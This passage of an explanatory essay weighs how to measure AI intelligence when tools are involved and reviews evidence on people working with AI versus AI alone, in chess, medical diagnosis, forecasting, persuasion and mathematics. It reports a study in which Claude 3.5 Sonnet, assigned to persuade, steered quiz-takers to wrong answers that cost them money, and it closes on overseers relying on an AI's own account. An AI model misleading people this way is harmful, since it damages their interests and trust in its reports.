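If somebody instead leaves a calculator on the desk, the agent moves from environment A to environment B and gets more answers right, but its intelligence stays at 1.7 because the formula had already counted both environments. The same agent with the same calculator can therefore have two different scores. The formula does not define where the agent ends, so whoever applies it has to decide whether the calculator is part of the agent or part of its environment.

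The formula does reward skill with tools. Another agent that was equally bad at multiplication but ignored the calculator on the desk would earn 0.1 in both environments, which would contribute only 0.9 to its score instead of 1.7. This fits the idea that cognitive capacity includes knowing how to use a calculator but not owning one.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, a system gets more credit the less a task resembles anything it has met, and less credit the more it knew at the start and the more experience it needed. Under this definition, a built-in calculator is part of what the system starts with,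 so it makes the system better at arithmetic but not more intelligent.

ARC Prize similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by counting moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that Astra learns such games efficiently once it is playing, but weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defined it, because Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and nobody knows how much to adjust for that. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of life.

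*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does not deduct credit for using tools. It grades AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one matches the top tenth. The paper's first principle is to judge a system by what it can do, whatever mechanism it uses, so a system would get full credit for work done with a built-in calculator. The paper classifies calculator software on its own as narrow and not AI.

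### Testing the parts or the whole

Two more recent proposals divide general intelligence into ten abilities, and they treat tools very differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten human abilities from a leading psychological theory and gave each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A user might not notice this, because developers have found workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions".

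A model with a very long context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, can reread a whole conversation and so seem to remember it. But rereading takes a lot of computing, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for work that builds up over days or weeks. A system can also use retrieval, which means searching the web or a collection of documents before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieval masks two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting memory of its own experience that it can update.

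Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also include memory among their ten abilities, but they would test the whole system with all its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the model alone would also reveal little about the product people use. They add that the human brain also has different parts for different jobs.

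They admit that it is awkward for the intelligence they attribute to a model to depend on its harness, and they compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when she gets a calculator. They also see a problem with particular tests. If a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures only how well it searches. So they agree with Hendrycks and colleagues more about individual tests than about the total.

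GPT-6 Astra's use of notes would be classified differently under the two proposals. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding product, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and can search what it saw earlier. Suppose it looks up on Friday why a repair failed on Monday. Under the whole-system rule this counts as remembering, because the notes are built in, and the parity principle would support this. Hendrycks and colleagues would have reason to call it another workaround. The difference matters in practice when the job requires more than looking things up. A programmer who has spent a week on a project usually understands it better by Friday, in a way that is hard to get from a file of notes.

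A company that wants to know whether an AI system can answer its customers should test it with the tools it will have in use, and so should anyone who wants to know how dangerous a system is. Berman and colleagues warn that tests of a model alone will understate what it can do with a good robot controller.

Testing the parts is better for finding out what a model still lacks, or what it could do if its search engine stopped working. It also comes closer to measuring cognitive capacity alone, while testing the whole system measures capacity and leverage together. But a machine scored against a list of human abilities can lose points for lacking one it doesn't need. If Astra's notes are always available and good enough for the work, a zero for memory does little to predict how well it will do the job.

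To compare AI systems with people, Burnell and colleagues would give both the same tools. They want the human participants to be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and most such adults can't program. A Python interpreter would be useful to nearly every current AI system but to very few of the people, so the test would partly measure who had learned to use it.

Some AI systems can also call on other AI systems. If those count as tools, the human participants should have an AI system too. Morris and colleagues left open whether people should have AI tools in such comparisons and thought the answer might depend on the task. For example, they thought that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids would be a more informative test of whether the car is safe enough than comparing it with a driver who has none.

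## People using AI compared with AI working alone

If human generality includes whatever AI can do, a person with an AI system should do at least as well as the same system working alone. In principle, the person can always do so by deferring to the system. Researchers can test whether people do so in practice by measuring the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

Most trials of AI at work don't test the AI working alone. The studies of support agents and business emails compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. They show that AI helped people, but not whether people using AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

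### Chess teams

Garry Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he tried a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer, and drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov credited their method. They knew how to make the programs look deeper into a position and when to trust one program over another. So they mostly contributed knowledge of chess programs, which helped because the programs still had weaknesses that a person could learn.

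Chess programs then improved until a person could add hardly anything, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers, also suggests this, because nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. This evidence is imperfect, because if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a player who did add something still couldn't win with it.

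For a time, people and computers together played the best chess, but that period has ended. Other fields may go the same way, though chess is unusually easy for a machine to practise, so it is a poor guide to how long that would take.

### A hundred experiments

The largest collection of evidence is now mainly of historical interest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people did much better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever was better alone.

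The table gives this second comparison as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |
| People better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |
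| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 measurements came from such tasks. The last two rows are more reliable, and they are evidence against the idea that people gain the abilities of the machines they use. People improved on the AI's results when they were already better than it at the task, but made its results worse when the AI was better.

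One research team ran the same experiment with two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone scored 55%, and people using the AI scored 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people using the AI scored 90%.

If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 12% of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45), and someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 88%. The same calculation for the birds gives 95%. Both tasks therefore left plenty of room for improvement, but people came close to achieving it only with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

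Language models can make this mistake too. The ones that Berman and colleagues put in charge of a robot controller overruled it when they shouldn't have.

In more than 95% of the cases tested, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the person and others to the AI in advance. Their average was positive, at +0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on. The collection also left out tasks that a person or an AI couldn't do alone, which may be where working together is most useful.

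AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023. If the pattern in the last two rows still holds, this improvement should have moved many tasks from the second-to-last row to the last.

### Learning when to defer

Participants in these experiments had little chance to find out how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions where people learned the right answer after each case.

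When people got feedback on results, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12). Without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17), although neither figure clearly differs from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers: explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so people plausibly need to see the results before explanations help them.

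No experiment in the collection gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback.

Three of the studies had data on individual trials. In these, people learned to go along with an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had some way of noticing that it was better. Going along with the AI would remove the losses in the table, but people who only do that just match its performance. To do better than the AI, they also have to recognise the cases where they know better.

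### Doctors

A doctor who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve its diagnoses if the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI models alone.

Suppose two doctors and an AI system vote on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each doctor 70%, the majority is right

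0.8 × 0.7² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7² = 82.6%

of the time, which is better than the AI. If each doctor is right only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 74.4%, and the hospital should ignore them. The doctors improve the vote only if each is right more than two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would each need to exceed 81%.

In a vote like this, the doctors and the models answer independently and a formula combines their answers, so the doctors never use the AI. The mixed groups are good evidence that doctors know things the models don't, but not that a doctor in charge of an AI system can use that knowledge.

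Two randomised trials tested doctors who could use an AI system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 and their usual reference materials scored 76%, and those with only the reference materials scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups, beating the doctors without it by 16 points. Some of its advantage may have come from the researchers' careful prompt, which the doctors didn't have. A second trial by much the same team, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), asked 92 doctors how they would treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

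Newer systems outperform doctors by a wider margin. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which has a language model play a panel of doctors. MAI-DxO first decides what to ask about the patient's history, then orders tests and revises its ideas as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

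The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without textbooks or web search solved 22% of the hard cases. So the older tools raised doctors' scores by about 14 points, and MAI-DxO scored another 47 points higher. The article also cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams, while the doctors in the study were generalists.

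These figures compare an AI system with doctors who had older tools, so they don't measure how well a doctor using MAI-DxO would do. If she accepted its every diagnosis, she would be right 83% of the time. To do better, she would have to spot its errors in the kind of case that doctors like her usually get wrong themselves.

Doctors did contribute before the test, by helping to design the system. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), roughly shows how much the design added. OpenAI's model o3 alone reached 78.6% accuracy while ordering tests worth $7,850 per case. With the panel, it reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. Most of the accuracy came from the model, and the design's greatest benefit was the potential savings on tests.

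Diagnosing real patients also takes more than reading a written case. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that another OpenAI model, o1, gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of early emergency cases. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that the AI it describes had only text, whereas a doctor also has to take in images, sounds and how the patient behaves. Someone has to notice that a patient is grey and sweating before the AI can be told. Microsoft has begun a study with patients at a Boston hospital, which should be a better test of what the doctor adds.

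### Two predictions from 2025

In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. They think people already perform close to the limit at such tasks, because much of what remains is chance.

Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who correctly says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, while one who says 70% can expect 0.17. Because the gap is so small, chance can hide a real difference in skill unless people answer a great many questions.

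In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasts in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Many stronger models have come out since, so the human lead in those results is weak evidence of who is ahead now. The prediction fails only if AI moves clearly ahead, so a tie would not refute it. Many of the test's questions are also about things like prices and weather, which a model might forecast better or worse than wars and elections.

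The comparison also has to specify what help the human teams may use. The original prediction allowed them "simple automated tools". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that advances in AI may improve both sides, for instance through research that leads to better training for forecasters. That is fair as long as the people make the forecasts themselves. If they may also consult the AI they are competing with, they can copy its answers and never fall behind, so the prediction can hardly fail.

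In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, and the people it misled earned less as a result.

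This result does not strictly refute the prediction. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no training, and the quiz-takers were misled about the answer rather than talked into giving up money knowingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests with small stakes, such as persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. But fraud also works mostly by making people believe false things, so the result is still a warning about the kind of harm they had in mind. A fairer test would compare current models with experienced salespeople or negotiators, with more at stake.

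### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results are of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

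Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That doesn't show how much help the model had, because a "single prompt" can be long. The one behind Google's operating system ran to thousands of lines. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the results, but no prompt could have contained the answer, because nobody knew it.

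People had contributed a lot before the model started. Mathematicians had posed the problems, many of them decades ago, and written the literature the model learned from. OpenAI's staff built the model and chose about 4,000 problems to give it. In the weeks around the release, OpenAI also took advice from a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish the results.

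OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. For 42% of the results, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. This automates most of the checking, but Lean only establishes that a proof leads to the statement someone has typed in. A mathematician still has to confirm that this is the statement people wanted proved, which requires understanding the question but not being able to find the proof.

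Nobody gave the same 4,000 problems to mathematicians working with the model, so the published results don't show how well a team would have done. The model fully solved only about 6% of the problems alone, and on those a partner could have added little except speed or a clearer proof. Human help would have mattered more on the others, some of which mathematicians might have taken further by suggesting an approach or noticing that a failed attempt was nearly right.

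### Adding skill, choosing goals and checking results

People can contribute skill to an AI system's work, as the chess amateurs did; choose its goal, as OpenAI's staff did when they picked the problems; and check the result. The evidence about these three roles is very uneven.

Nearly all the experiments are about skill. They suggest that people improve on the AI's results when they are better at the task or make different mistakes, and often make them worse when the AI is much better. This is a problem for the view that people automatically acquire the abilities of the systems they use. A defender could answer that a hospital can compare doctors, AI, and doctors with AI, then use whichever does best, so it would never do worse than the AI alone. But if the AI alone does best, using it has not made the doctors more intelligent.

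The experiments only partly cover checking. When a person has the final say over each answer, it is hard to separate their checking from the skill they add, and a checker who improves a weak system's results can worsen a strong one's. Suppose a checker rejects 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones, and the questions are yes-or-no, so rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

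| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Accuracy with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 40 | 88% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 92% |
| 95% | 30 | 48 | 93% |
| 99% | 6 | 50 | 95% |

Her skill is the same in every row, but she does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 92% of the time, assuming all errors are equally bad. If a missed mistake is ten times as bad as a needless rejection, she is worth employing even in the last row. A bank, for example, might accept delaying fifty honest payments to stop six fraudulent ones. Most of the experiments measure only average accuracy, so they would not detect this benefit.

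The experiments comparing people using AI with AI working alone show almost nothing about choosing goals, because the researchers set the task and decided what counted as a good answer. Participants asked to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, could not reject the task as a waste of time. Narayanan and Kapoor think anyone who has outsourced software development knows how surprisingly hard it is to specify what we want. AI may learn to make some of these choices well. A model could become better than most mathematicians at picking fruitful problems. Other choices depend on what the person affected values. An AI system may know better than a patient how likely an operation is to leave her in pain, but not how much pain she should be willing to accept for another year of work.

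A person can have the power to overrule an AI system that outperforms her at every task, because that power comes from laws, contracts and control of the equipment. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation without knowing more medicine than the surgeon, and a football referee can send off a player who is much better at the game than she is. The person overseeing the system can use her power well only if she can tell when something has gone wrong, which may get harder if she has to rely on the system's own account of what it did.
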